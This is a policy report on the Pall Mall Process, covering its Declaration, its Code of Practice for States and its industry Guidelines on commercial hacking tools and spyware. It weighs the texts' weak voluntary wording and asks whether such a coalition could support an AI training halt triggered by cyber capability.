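# The Pall Mall Process: its members, its voluntary commitments, and whether its design could support an AI halt triggered by cyber capability

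## Commercial hacking tools and the start of the Pall Mall Process

The Pall Mall Process is a diplomatic initiative to limit the spread and abuse of hacking tools that companies sell. The United Kingdom and France launched it in London on 6 February 2024, at a conference that produced a joint statement, the Declaration. Governments met again in Paris in April 2025, when they adopted a Code of Practice for States, and in November 2026, when some endorsed guidelines for industry. All three texts are soft law, meaning international commitments that are not legally binding. A government that formally supports one is called an endorsing state, and nobody gains a legal claim against it under the text if it later does nothing.

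Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, reported that AI's possible effect on the Process had become a key topic by the November 2026 meetings. An AI model that can find software flaws and write the code to exploit them does part of the work these companies charge for. Governments could respond with a cyber-triggered halt, an agreed stop to the training of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) that begins when a model reaches a stated level of offensive cyber capability. The Pall Mall Process relies on willing governments and non-binding texts. Whether a coalition built this way could support a halt depends on what endorsing states have done about the less demanding commitments they have already made, and on how much more a halt would require.

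### What companies sell, and to whom

Hacking a phone or computer usually starts with a vulnerability, which is a flaw in its software. Code that uses the flaw is called an exploit. While no fix exists, the exploit is called a zero-day, and it works even against people who install every update. Once the software's maker releases a patch, the exploit works only against people who have not installed it.

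Different firms handle different stages. *Principles for state approaches to commercial cyber intrusion capabilities*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House (Shires, 2024), describes researchers who find vulnerabilities and sell what they know, brokers who trade in exploits, and integrators who build exploits into larger tools. Companies at the top of the chain do everything for the customer except choose the target.

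The best-known finished product is spyware. The working definitions annexed to the Declaration (UK government, *The Pall Mall Process*, 2025) describe it as software that gives the customer remote access to a device without the consent of its user or owner. The customer can then copy, alter or delete data on the device, and in some cases record calls, switch on the camera or track the device's location. Other firms carry out the break-in themselves as a paid service, and the customer names a target and receives the information. Hackers-for-hire do similar work as individuals or loose groups, using their own tools, and sometimes choose the targets themselves.

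Diplomats call all this commercial cyber intrusion capability, or CCIC. A CCIC is a tool or service that a company sells for getting into a computer or phone without its owner's permission. The term excludes security testing, because the owner has agreed to the attack. It also excludes bug bounties, which are rewards that companies pay to people who report flaws so that the maker can fix them.

Criminals buy some of these goods, but governments are the spyware trade's most important customers. Many vendors, including the Israeli company NSO Group, which makes the spyware Pegasus, deal only with governments, according to *The Pall Mall Process on Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (Herpig and Paulus, 2024). The paper cites a leak from another vendor, Hacking Team, that showed more than 40 million euros in revenue from government contracts. States that lack the engineers to build such tools can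 buy them instead. In *John Scott-Railton Delivers Testimony to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, Scott-Railton called these buyers the "pay-to-play" tier and told the US committee that many of the developers who supply them are veterans of the intelligence services of American allies. Even well-resourced governments get some of their surveillance tools from private companies, according to *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

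### One tool, two uses

Spyware works the same way on a drug trafficker's phone as on a reporter's, copying the messages and sending them to whoever is running the operation. The difference between a criminal investigation and an abuse is who picked the target, under what law, and whether anyone independent reviewed the decision.

Shires notes that researchers, brokers and integrators commonly claim, rightly or wrongly, not to know what their customers do with the product, and that they have little incentive to find out. Intelligence analysts face a similar difficulty. In *From the cyber proliferation threat all the way to Pall Mall*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Annabel W asked how an analyst can judge intent when the developer, seller or investor is one or more steps removed from the attack.

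Governments usually authorise these operations under their own national law, so even when there is a warrant, the two sides disagree about whether an operation is a malicious hack or lawful intelligence work.

Greece is a good example because it is a democracy and a member of the European Union. Investigations there followed disclosures that government operators had used Predator spyware to hack the phones of the journalist Thanasis Koukakis and of Nikos Androulakis, an opposition leader and member of the European Parliament (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). The European Parliament set up a committee on spyware in 2022. According to *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (2024), a report by DFRLab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, the committee concluded that the Greek government had facilitated the export of Predator, and that Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, a militia with a record of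 reported war crimes, had then abused it. Redress has been slow across Europe. *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026) describes European victims who face years in court while governments invoke national security.

Shires distinguishes between treating commercial hacking tools as a proliferation problem and treating them as a misuse problem. A government concerned about proliferation will try to shrink the market, or at least keep the tools within a small group of states, while one concerned about misuse can accept a market of any size as long as customers behave responsibly. The full title of the Pall Mall Process includes both aims, "tackling the proliferation and irresponsible use" of these capabilities, so a government can endorse the Process and continue to buy the tools.

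Few governments have tried to show how spyware benefits them, so the public record consists mostly of abuses. DFRLab's researchers acknowledge this bias. They add that lawful and abusive use overlap, and that often little more than good intentions and a cursory legal review separates them.

### The size of the market

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much money is in the commercial hacking market. DFRLab's researchers traced the most widely cited estimate, $12 billion, to a 2019 *New York Times* article that gave no source for it.

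Counts of buyers are firmer, though they come from intelligence agencies that keep most of their evidence secret. In April 2023 the NCSC assessed that more than 80 countries had bought spyware over the previous decade, according to The Record's *More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns*. American intelligence agencies counted at least 74 between 2011 and 2023. By July 2026 the British estimate had risen to about 100, more than half the governments in the world, according to *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). These counts include any state that has ever bought such a tool, so they show how far the tools have spread but very little about how often anyone uses them.

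DFRLab's researchers mapped 435 entities in 42 countries on the selling side of the spyware market, using records from 1992 to 2023. Only 49 of them are vendors. The rest are subsidiaries, suppliers, partner firms, holding companies, 95 investors and 179 named individuals. The researchers call the dataset incomplete. A later Atlantic Council count, reported in beSpacific's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024* (2025), reached 561 entities in 46 countries, though better searching may explain some of the increase. Bromley and Maletta found 188 manufacturers in 31 states, but their count includes makers of the equipment that telephone networks use for lawful interception as well as makers of spyware.

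The industry's share of zero-days may be a better sign of its technical strength. Google's threat researchers attributed half of the zero-day exploits they discovered in 2023, and 64 per cent of those in mobile and browser software, to spyware vendors. In February 2024, Annabel W gave the NCSC's forecast that the sector and the threat from it would "almost certainly" grow over the next five years unless something changed.

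### What governments had already tried

Three kinds of instrument existed before 2024.

The United Nations framework for responsible state behaviour in cyberspace had the widest membership. Groups of government experts wrote its voluntary norms, and the General Assembly endorsed them by consensus. Under three of the norms, states should seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools, respect human rights online, and encourage people who find vulnerabilities to report them. The last of these conflicts with the spyware trade, because a government that has paid for a zero-day has a strong reason to keep the flaw secret. The product may stop working once the software's maker learns of it. Herpig and Paulus think it highly likely that buying such tools breaches the norm to some degree, but states have never agreed on what the norm requires. The UN talks continue in a new permanent body, which held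 its first substantive session in July 2026, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*.

Export controls, which require a company to get a government licence before sending listed goods abroad, had more effect. The main international list belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and covers 42 countries. The arrangement is also non-binding, but its members typically write the list into their own law. In 2013 they added "intrusion software" to the list. Security researchers objected, and the members revised the wording after a long delay. Bromley and Maletta credit export controls with significant results, but note that software crosses borders electronically, so licensing offices need digital forensics skills that smaller states may lack. They also see little room for the Wassenaar members to lead on new controls in the present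 international climate.

The United States used its own trade restriction lists more aggressively. In 2021 the Commerce Department added NSO Group and another spyware vendor, Candiru. In March 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that posed a risk to national security or that foreign governments had misused.

The third instrument was a joint statement on commercial spyware, issued the same month by the United States and ten other governments, including Britain and France. It was not legally binding, but it was fairly pointed. The eleven governments acknowledged that democracies as well as authoritarian regimes had misused spyware. They pledged to set "robust guardrails and procedures" for their own use, to stop exports to buyers likely to use the tools maliciously, and to share information about the trade.

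### Why London and Paris wanted another forum

Britain and France had both joined that statement, but they wanted an initiative with a wider scope and more participants. The statement covered only spyware, while the market also includes exploit brokers and hackers-for-hire. It had eleven supporters, and the two governments wanted to bring in states that hosted vendors or were accused of abuse. They also wanted companies and researchers to take part, which is harder to arrange in intergovernmental bodies.

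Britain and France had agreed at a leaders' summit in March 2023 to act on the problem together. The UK government's *Cybersecurity* (2024), a joint communiqué with France, traces the Process to that summit, to discussions at the 2023 Paris Peace Forum, and to the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, an earlier French-led declaration open to companies as well as states. The two governments also promised to keep working through the UN. British officials were pleased with the AI Safety Summit they had hosted in 2023, where both the United States and China signed a declaration, and The Record's *Britain and France assemble diplomats for international agreement on spyware* describes Lancaster House as an apparent attempt to repeat it.

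In 2025, some participants complained that the two hosts, Britain and France, were trying to restrict other countries' access to these tools while championing their own spyware industries, according to *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026).

### Lancaster House and the Declaration

The conference gathered 34 states, 39 companies and 26 civil society representatives, according to the security firm NCC Group, which attended. Google, Microsoft and BAE Systems were among the companies. The Foreign Office had also announced that vendors of intrusion tools would attend, but Martin notes that the firms whose products had featured in abuse cases were absent. Fewer names appear under the Declaration. It originally listed 25 states and two regional organisations, with 14 entries for industry and 12 for civil society and academia. Slovenia joined a year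 later.

The participants built the text around four "pillars".

Accountability means acting within international and domestic law and, "as appropriate", holding to account states and companies that break it. Precision means developing and using these capabilities in ways that avoid or reduce unintended, illegal or irresponsible consequences. Oversight means that both sellers and buyers should have checks to keep the activity lawful and responsible, which "may" draw on principles such as necessity and proportionality. Transparency concerns whether companies and their customers understand their own supply chains. The pillar doesn't mention informing the public or people whose phones have been hacked.

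The participants described the pillars only as "helpful to frame our future engagement". They did not ban any product or category of customer, or set up any reporting. They resolved to "explore the parameters" of legitimate and responsible use, leaving the central dispute unresolved. Their only commitment with a date was to hold another conference in France in 2025.

Herpig and Paulus concluded that the text "hardly goes beyond a mere declaration of intent". Its status was also unclear, because the British government called it an international agreement that participants had signed, but the document has no signatories and only lists states and organisations as "represented". They objected more strongly to its scope. The organisers confined the Process to commercial products, which left out the tools that governments build for themselves, and said little about the public money that sustains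 the industry. This was a retreat from the 2023 joint statement, even though ten of that statement's eleven supporters, all but Costa Rica, also backed the Declaration. Herpig and Paulus suspected that the hosts had given up substance to gain more supporters, and advised them to return to working only with liberal democracies.

That criticism of the text is fair, but it is a bit hard on the decision to accept weaker wording in order to include more governments. The eleven governments behind the stronger statement already agreed with one another and had no obvious way to bring in others. The Declaration's participants included Greece, Cyprus, Italy, the African Union and the Gulf Cooperation Council, all of which have spyware companies or allegations of abuse, either at home or among their member states. Whether their participation was worth the weaker wording depends on what came next.

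Paulus has since taken a more favourable view of the method. In July 2026 she told Panagiotopoulos that earlier cyber initiatives had attracted many states but produced few results. She said the Pall Mall organisers wanted a small group of like-minded states (governments that already agree on most diplomatic questions and so can settle a text quickly) and a narrowly defined problem.

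## What the Code for states and the Guidelines for companies ask

Fourteen months after the Declaration, governments meeting in Paris agreed on a longer and more specific text. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) keeps the Declaration's four pillars and attaches policy measures to each. The Guidelines of November 2026 cover the companies that sell the tools. Neither text is binding, so the wording determines how much a government has promised and whether anyone could tell if it broke that promise.

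Each of the Code's four pillars has a principle, followed by the words "we will commit to" and a set of commitments. There are 13 commitments in total. Each is followed by a list of practices that opens with "Practices include", and the lists contain 47 practices altogether. The word "include" means the practices are only examples, so a government can say that it has met a commitment in some other way without following any of them.

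### The four pillars

More than a third of the practices concern accountability. Endorsing states commit to national rules for developing, buying, selling and using CCICs, and to export controls. Licensing officials should weigh the risk that a buyer will use the tool for internal repression or serious human rights abuses. They should also tie each licence to a specific customer and a defined purpose. Governments should check that their published guidance explains what the law requires of exporters. Brockmann's (2026) *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* explains to endorsing states how such controls can apply to intrusion tools.

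Several of the Code's practices use governments' position as customers. These include assessing their vendors against cybersecurity standards and human rights principles, and exploring formal procedures for excluding those that fall short. Another practice covers penalties for people and companies that carry out, facilitate or benefit from irresponsible use, such as criminal proceedings, financial restrictions and travel bans. "Facilitating" and "benefiting" are broad enough to cover brokers and investors as well as the company that makes the product.

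The last commitment under accountability is to support victims. Governments should provide procedures for people who seek redress, "where necessary", and work together on investigations that cross borders. They should give security advice to people at high risk, such as journalists, human rights defenders and officials. But the practices don't include telling people that the government has hacked their phones, even years after an investigation has closed, and people who never learn of the hacking can't use a redress procedure.

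The Code's practices under Precision mostly concern governments' own hacking. The Code asks endorsing states to prepare a national position on responsible use and to use tools only as necessary for lawful purposes, such as national defence or the investigation of serious crime. It also asks officials to test each decision to use a tool against principles such as proportionality, necessity and time limits. The Code describes these principles as "nationally determined", so each government chooses its own. The remaining practices concern training, sharing knowledge between ministries, and comparing national rules so that vendors have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules.

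On oversight, the Code asks governments to record who authorised each use and to have an independent body review it. That body could be a court, an independent authority or the national legislature, and it should have enough money and technical knowledge to understand the tools. Another commitment covers government hackers who leave for the private sector, the veterans Scott-Railton had described to the US committee. Its practices include possible controls on researchers who work under government contract. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American group that campaigns for legal room for security research, warned that such controls could become restrictive licensing for the whole profession.

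The transparency pillar covers information about the market and the supply chain. Governments that follow it consider requiring the vendors they buy from to check their own customers, and look for ways to protect spyware researchers from lawsuits meant to intimidate them.

They also define a process for deciding what to do with vulnerabilities. An agency that finds a flaw can report it to the manufacturer or keep it for hacking, and the Code does not favor either option. Because the Code refers to "discovered" vulnerabilities, it is unclear whether the process covers zero-days that an agency buys. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that the Code does not require governments to notify the software's manufacturer when they buy or use a zero-day. The Code also does not prohibit purchases of high-risk spyware.

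### How the wording sets the strength of a promise

Each practice begins with a verb, and the verbs differ a great deal in how much they demand.

| Opening verb | Number of practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ensuring | 7 | Licensing decisions take the risk of repression into account; officials record who authorised a use |
| Encouraging | 5 | Companies publish procedures for handling reported flaws; academics continue to research the tools |
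| Exploring | 17 | Excluding irresponsible vendors; giving people a way to report abuse; reporting on oversight |
| Other verbs | 18 | Assessing vendors; limiting use to lawful purposes; defining a process for discovered vulnerabilities |

Seventeen of the 47 practices begin with "Exploring". Two more begin with "Seeking opportunities" and "Identifying opportunities", and are about as demanding. Some of the 17 are minor, such as exchanging examples of good practice, but they also include several of the measures that would cost vendors business or make governments more open: updating export control lists, excluding vendors from procurement, encouraging vendors to examine their effects on human rights, reporting on oversight, and publishing more about how the state buys and uses the tools.

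"Ensuring" is much stronger, but it often introduces something governments already had to do. Four of the seven practices that start with the word concern the conduct of a government's own officials. One of the four is that a government's use of CCICs should not violate human rights, which was already a legal duty for any state that had joined the main human rights treaties.

The 13 commitments use firmer verbs than the practices, and none begins with "Exploring", but they are also vaguer. For example, governments commit to "incentivising responsible activity across the market", but most of the specific steps that might achieve this are only things to explore. A few practices are both firm and specific. An outsider could find out whether a government has defined a process for vulnerabilities, whether it assesses its vendors, and whether a court or another independent body reviews its hacking.

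The Code asks states to identify possible punitive measures and ways to protect security researchers, but not to adopt them. *Tackling the Proliferation of Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (Paulus 2025) counts financial sanctions, travel restrictions and indictments among the Code's punitive measures. But the relevant practice begins "Identifying policy levers", so a government that lists possible sanctions and imposes none has followed it. The paper also says that states commit to protecting security researchers from intimidating lawsuits, while the Code has them identify opportunities to do so.

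Qualifiers weaken the promises further. One applies to the whole list, since all the practices are "subject to national legal frameworks and the inherent limitations of national jurisdictions". Others are local:

- "To the extent possible" applies to national rules and to independent oversight.
- "Where applicable" and "as appropriate" apply to export controls.
- "Where relevant" applies to the national position on government use, and to customer checks by vendors.
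- "As far as possible" applies to the money and expertise that oversight bodies receive.
- "Where the distribution of authority within Government allows it" applies to meetings between the agencies that use the tools.

Some of these conditions are reasonable. A country with no spyware companies has no spyware exports to license, and ministers in many countries cannot give orders to a court or an independent police force. But each government decides for itself whether a condition applies.

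### What it would take to breach a clause

Under one of the Code's firmest practices, a government should license the export of a CCIC only for a specific end-user and a defined "lawful and legitimate purpose", and only where the application "does not raise concerns" about responsible use or the tool ending up with someone else.

Suppose a company in an endorsing state applies to sell spyware to the interior ministry of a country whose police have hacked reporters' phones, and the licensing office approves the sale. To show a breach, a critic would first have to show that the sale needed a licence. If the product is not on the national control list, or the company ships it from a subsidiary abroad, there may be no licensing decision to criticise. If there is a licence, it will probably name the ministry as the end-user and fighting terrorism as the purpose, which makes that part of the practice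 easy to satisfy.

The remaining question is whether the officials handling the application had concerns. If they recorded none, the condition is formally met. To show otherwise, the critic would need to see the file, which the government is unlikely to publish. Even then, the government could reply that the export practices apply only "where applicable and as appropriate", and that the same clause warns against "undue market restrictions" on other states. A breach of this clause is therefore possible, but proving one would probably take a leak or a court case.

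The neighbouring practice is weaker because officials need only consider the risk of repression and can still approve the sale. The governments behind the 2023 joint statement had pledged to stop such exports.

The weakest commitments are nearly impossible to breach. To follow the practice on excluding vendors, a government need only explore "opportunities to establish or enhance formal processes" for doing so. It could comply by holding one meeting and deciding to do nothing. It could also comply for a while without holding any meeting, because there is no deadline and it can say it has not finished exploring.

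### What counts as irresponsible use

Much of the Code depends on the word "responsible". The preface defines irresponsible use as use that threatens security, human rights or the stability of cyberspace, lacks appropriate safeguards and oversight, or is inconsistent with international law or the UN framework for state behaviour. This definition is qualified by the phrase "with due regard to domestic law where relevant".

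The Code's wording is less clear than that paraphrase. It lists the threats first, then a comma, then the phrases about safeguards and law, with no "or" between the two parts. Each item could be a separate test, so that any use without proper oversight is irresponsible. Or a use might have to threaten something and also lack oversight or break the law, in which case a government could defend a threatening operation by citing a judge's approval. The second sentence of the definition is clearer. It rules out targeting people on discriminatory grounds and violating rights such as freedom of expression, and it repeats the treaty rule against arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy.

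Paulus objects that national and international law can conflict, and the definition refers to both without ranking them. A national law might let police hack a journalist's phone to identify a source, and a judge might properly approve the hack under that law, but a human rights court would call it a violation of press freedom. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its own laws to justify breaking a treaty, so a government that has joined a human rights treaty should lose in court if it argues that national law allowed the hack. It could still make that argument to other endorsing states and quote the Code in support.

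Paulus adds that some of the standards are too vague to apply, because states have never worked out what the UN framework or "the stability of cyberspace" means for a particular operation. The Code also uses "legal", "lawful", "legitimate" and "responsible", which do not necessarily mean the same thing.

Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a law professor and former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, told Panagiotopoulos that the Process moves governments from denying that they use spyware to embracing it, and that the framework "encourages, recognizes, and anticipates further spyware use". Her June 2026 policy paper was the first systematic analysis of the Code's shortcomings, according to the University of Minnesota Law School (2026). *International Human Rights Legal Compliance Must Be At the Center*, an article in the *Minnesota Journal of International Law*, describes warnings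 from civil society and human rights experts that states may write soft-law standards that are weaker than their existing legal obligations.

Ní Aoláin is right that the Code takes continued use for granted. Governments that write a national position on hacking and train officials to deploy the tools are planning to keep using them. But so many governments already own such tools that few would have supported a text that treated all use as illegitimate. The Code does not cancel any treaty, and its preface lists several that continue to apply. The more likely harm is that governments will come to treat its loose definition as the main standard.

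The Code also defines proliferation loosely, as the "uncontrolled dissemination" of CCICs in a way that significantly increases both access and the potential for irresponsible use. A licensed sale to a government that has never owned spyware would probably not count, because the exporting state controlled it. The Code thus treats proliferation mostly as a problem of misuse. Paulus sees a blind spot here, because a buyer that looks responsible when the sale is licensed may have new leaders a few years later, and they will inherit the tool.

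### Asking about permission instead

Shires had proposed a different test in October 2024, six months before governments adopted the Code, in research that the British Foreign Office funded. He would call an intrusion permissioned if the user, owner or operator of the device has agreed to it, as when a bank hires testers to break into its own network, and unpermissioned otherwise. Police hacking under a warrant is unpermissioned by this test, as are ransomware and the surveillance of journalists.

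Shires avoided the word "authorised" because a judge can authorise a hack without the phone owner's knowledge. He also left out the manufacturer's permission because a company can build a secret way into its products without its customers' agreement.

Nearly everyone wants security testing to continue, and fear of harming it has held up earlier regulation, including export controls. If governments separate the two markets, they can encourage the permissioned one and regulate the other without accidentally restricting testers. Paulus thinks this distinction may be easier to apply than the morally charged argument about responsibility.

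Shires's distinction between permissioned and unpermissioned intrusion works poorly when a device's owner and user disagree. A husband who owns the phone his wife uses might agree to spyware on it, and this would seem to count as permissioned, because the definition requires permission from "either" the user, the owner or the operator. A larger limit is that the distinction doesn't settle the dispute over government hacking, because all contested state hacking is unpermissioned.

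Shires therefore added principles for that category, some of them stricter than anything in the Code. States would openly acknowledge that they hack for military, security and policing purposes. They would not pay companies to carry out unpermissioned intrusions independently on their behalf, so hackers-for-hire would lose their government customers. The governments in Paris kept the language of responsibility, but they addressed part of Shires's concern. Under the Code, endorsing states define legitimate cybersecurity uses and avoid export controls that hinder them.

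### What the Code leaves out

The largest omission, carried over from the Declaration, is tools that governments build for themselves. If an agency stops buying spyware and has its own engineers write it instead, the text does not cover the new tool, even if the agency uses it on the same people. Shires had recommended that states apply standards at least as high to tools they develop internally, or pass to one another, as to those they buy. Paulus, who had criticised the same gap in the Declaration, expected some of the practices to extend to tools built in-house. A court that reviews an agency's use of bought spyware may well review its other hacking too.

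The commercial limit also excludes tools that nobody sells. Paulus mentions exploits freely available online, and Metasploit, a security-testing program with a free version. She thinks leaving them out will make the supply chain harder to map, because commercial products draw on free ones. The Code would probably also exclude an AI model that can write exploits if it is free for anyone to download.

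AI appears only in the Code's preface, not in any of its 47 practices. In the preface, the endorsing states recognise that AI can improve cyber defence, but they also expect it to make intrusion tools more available and harder to monitor and regulate. The states resolved to keep the Code up to date with the threat, so they could add something about AI to the practices later.

The Code sets no deadlines. Endorsing states "intend to regularly review progress", but the Code doesn't say when the first review will happen or who will carry it out. States don't have to report to one another, and a government that endorses the Code and ignores it faces no penalty. Paulus suggested that governments set a timeline and fill in a standard survey, and that academics and civil society groups keep a public record of progress and violations. She doubted that governments on such friendly terms would ever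 criticise each other in public. By July 2026 she was more pessimistic, and told Panagiotopoulos that many governments consider intrusion tools important to their security and are unlikely to accept any accountability mechanism voluntarily.

### The Guidelines for companies

The Code affects companies only through the governments that buy from them and regulate them. A British government notice, *UK and France seek views on commercial cyber intrusion industry practices* (2025), announced in November that the two hosts had begun work on "complementary guidelines" for companies on the responsible development, sale and operation of the tools.

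Starks lists the four parts of the finished Guidelines as compliance with regulations and norms, due diligence, risk management, and monitoring of compliance. Compliance includes obeying export controls. Due diligence means checking the people a company deals with, above all its customers. The hosts' consultation had found customer vetting central to good practice, along with checks on suppliers and openness about who ultimately owns a business. According to a summary that Panagiotopoulos saw, companies did these things unevenly, depending on size, maturity and commitment.

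The Guidelines say a company should have a process for assessing risks and should use technical controls, such as encryption, to limit access to its products. After a sale, it should keep monitoring who can use the tool. Martin adds that companies should have systems for reporting abuse, and that the Guidelines apply to businesses that finance the tools as well as those that make and sell them. Paulus had urged the organisers to involve venture capital and private equity firms, because investors can influence companies that regulators cannot reach.

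Governments endorsed this text but industry organisations did not, so a company that ignores it breaks no promise of its own. The French foreign ministry tried to give the text more weight, telling reporters that "a voluntary code is not, however, an optional code". In the same statement, the ministry said the Guidelines do not call into question "uses that states consider legitimate" in defence, security and policing, which leaves the states that buy from these companies to decide which uses are legitimate.

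Companies might follow the Guidelines if it helped them win contracts. CyberScoop's *Industry, government, nonprofits weigh voluntary rules for commercial hacking tools* reports that at a conference in Washington in January 2026, a foreign government's representative said governments could shun vendors who did not subscribe and discourage others from buying from them. Another participant suggested that governments could streamline purchasing so that a company that followed the rules could sell to several governments at once. Some of the audience were unconvinced, and one said nothing so far had made them want to take part.

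Paulus had foreseen that many companies would follow easy rules but little would change, and that strict rules might have just as small an effect on the market because few companies would follow them.

### Stopping sales and support

Martin reports that the Guidelines say companies should halt sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. This is the most demanding provision in the Guidelines and the closest the Pall Mall texts come to a halt triggered by cyber capability, because it names a condition under which companies should stop.

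The threshold appears fairly low, because a credible risk of abuse is enough and a company does not have to wait for proof. The inclusion of support is also important, because spyware needs new exploits as old vulnerabilities are patched. A customer who loses the vendor's support may still have a working tool, but it will become less useful with each update to the phones it targets.

The weak point is that, in practice, the company makes the first judgement about whether a risk is credible, and it loses a customer if it decides that the risk is real. Neither Martin nor Starks mentions an outside body that rules on this, or a test for how serious misuse has to be.

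The evidence is likely to be disputed as well. A company could learn of misuse from a court case, from researchers who find its spyware on a journalist's phone, or from its own monitoring. The advice to keep monitoring who can use a tool should make it harder for suppliers to plead ignorance. But a vendor that knows only which officials have access can still truthfully say it has no evidence of whose phones they are hacking.

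The Guidelines contain no penalty for a company that carries on selling. Martin writes that the pressure is expected to come from governments that buy the tools and license their export. That could work when the misuse happens abroad, because a government could refuse to buy from a company that supplies an abusive foreign regime. It is much less likely to work when the abusive customer is the vendor's own government or a close ally of the licensing state, or when the licensing state helps the export along, as the European Parliament's committee found in Greece. Licensing decisions are also covered by the Code's export practices, under which officials judge their own concerns.

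### What civil society asked for

Natalia Krapiva of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, told Starks that civil society had pushed for mandatory kill switches, more transparency and stronger due diligence requirements. A kill switch would let a vendor disable a tool that the customer already has. Ending sales and support does not do that, and a customer with a working exploit could keep using it until somebody fixed the flaw. The idea had been under discussion since at least January, when the foreign government's representative in Washington asked whether companies should have "responsibility for a kill switch", CyberScoop reported. The final text does not include a mandatory switch.

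Governments have reason to resist a remote off switch. Police in the middle of a kidnapping case would not want a foreign company to be able to turn off their equipment. An intelligence agency would like it even less, because a vendor that can disable a tool remotely may also be able to see when the agency is using it.

According to Martin, the Guidelines ask companies only to "consider" remedies for people whose human rights have been harmed. Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre told Starks that states should guarantee that victims are notified and compensated, attach binding conditions to public purchases, and move from voluntary guidance to enforceable law.

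The groups did have some influence. Allison Pytlak, who runs the cyber programme at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, said that earlier versions of the Guidelines focused more on national security and proliferation, and that the negotiations produced a better balance with human rights. But she said that although governments are taking steps at home, "there isn't really a feedback or reporting mechanism" for tracking them.

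## How governments, companies and civil society draft the texts

Diplomats call the Pall Mall Process multistakeholder because companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments, though not on equal terms. The British and French foreign ministries convene the conferences, run the consultations and write the drafts. Other governments, companies, academics and campaigners comment on the drafts and propose changes. In 2024 the UK government published the Declaration in the joint name of states, industry, academia and civil society. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States*, however, opens with the words "We as States and international organisations", and only governments and international organisations can endorse it. A company or campaign group that dislikes the Code's final wording therefore has no endorsement to withhold.

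### From a questionnaire to the Code

Work on the Code began with a questionnaire that Britain and France ran from August to October 2024, asking for views on good practice and on where it was missing. They included organisations that had not been at Lancaster House. They received 73 responses, according to the Pall Mall Process' *Consultation on Good Practices Summary Report*: 21 from states, 31 from industry, and 21 from academia and civil society. They also held virtual workshops.

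The organisers asked governments to fill out a survey of what they already did, and used it as a basis for the draft. Paulus reports that foreign ministries had to consult other ministries and agencies to answer it. She later told Panagiotopoulos that the drafting started debates inside governments that had not taken place before. She gave no examples, but the claim is plausible, because diplomats who have to describe their country's rules on hacking must first ask the police and intelligence agencies whether such rules exist.

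The UK government published the summary of the consultation on 8 January 2025, with a notice on every page that it was not British or French policy. Some respondents thought that international human rights law already defines legitimate use, while others doubted that any single definition was achievable. Some disliked the word "proliferation" because it made the whole market sound harmful. Several blamed governments for most of the irresponsible activity, since governments are the main customers and have offered higher and higher prices. Respondents also worried that nobody would know who was responsible for damage from an AI-driven intrusion, and that existing laws might be inadequate for the speed and autonomy of AI systems.

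Many of the practices in the Pall Mall Process report reappear in the Code, including independent oversight, checks on vendors and protection for researchers who investigate spyware. The Code does not include the international oversight mechanism for the market that some respondents wanted. It covers only tools that an agency buys, although some respondents described national rules that treat bought and built tools alike. Governments took the looser option on legitimate use and left each state to determine its own principles. The preface mentions AI.

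In November 2024, when outsiders still had no draft to work on, participants met at the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference, to discuss the results of the consultation. Pablo Rice, a participant, recalled that civil society had by then largely run out of things to contribute because it had no substantive material to respond to. His account appears with those of other participants in *Paris, Pall Mall and a Code of Practice for Cyber Capabilities*, published by RUSI, a London defence think tank.

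The idea of a code came from the Montreux Document, a non-binding text on private military companies. The hosts circulated a draft to governments and outside participants and revised it in response to their comments. According to The Record's *As spyware market continues to expand*, participants sent tracked changes to a shared document, and each government then decided whether to endorse the result.

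Under this procedure no single government can block a text, whereas any government could in a UN negotiation that runs by consensus. A government that dislikes the wording can try to change it and, if that fails, stay out. Paulus notes that several states took part in the consultations and conferences without endorsing the Code. The hosts have a reason to accommodate such states, because they may lose a supporter with each objection they ignore.

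According to the French Foreign Ministry (2025), 45 states and international organisations attended the final conference in Paris on 3 and 4 April 2025. Twenty-one countries endorsed the Code on the second day.

### How the Guidelines differed

For the Code, governments wrote rules for themselves. For the Guidelines they wrote rules for companies.

The British notice of 20 November 2025, *UK and France seek views on commercial cyber intrusion industry practices*, announced a "private consultation". Participants had to register their contact details, which the UK might share with France, before they received the questionnaire. They had until 22 December. techUK (2025), a British technology trade association, passed the invitation on to vulnerability researchers and exploit developers.

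Diplomats told Panagiotopoulos that the hosts received 68 responses, 27 of them from private industry. The companies were from regions including the United States, Europe and the Middle East. Industry sent four fewer responses than in 2024, even though the new text was about industry. The totals do not show how many of these companies sell intrusion tools and how many sell protection against them, which matters more than how many responded.

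Drafting continued through 2026. As of 30 October, the final rounds of negotiation were still to come, according to *Apple notifications alert victims in 99 countries about mercenary spyware infections* (Starks, 2026). Governments adopted the text on 11 November.

### What outside participants changed

Security companies can point to wording in the Code that matches what their industry asked for. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group run by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, pressed the drafters not to confuse ethical hacking with malicious intrusion, and the Code recognizes penetration testing and bug bounties as lawful and beneficial. The Council says this recognition directly reflects its work, but the drafters might have included it anyway, since hardly anyone involved wanted to restrict security testing.

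Human rights groups got less of what they wanted. Elina Castillo Jiménez, who leads advocacy at Amnesty International's Security Lab, said in CyberScoop's *Cyber experts offer lukewarm praise for voluntary code* that the Code had "positive elements" but was disappointing on victim support and human rights. The Guidelines were also a compromise and left out the kill switches campaigners had wanted. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now told Starks that they clearly came from participants "with often contradicting views". Paulus is more positive about the Code. Several outside participants saw their input in the final text, which she takes as evidence that the organisers included them meaningfully.

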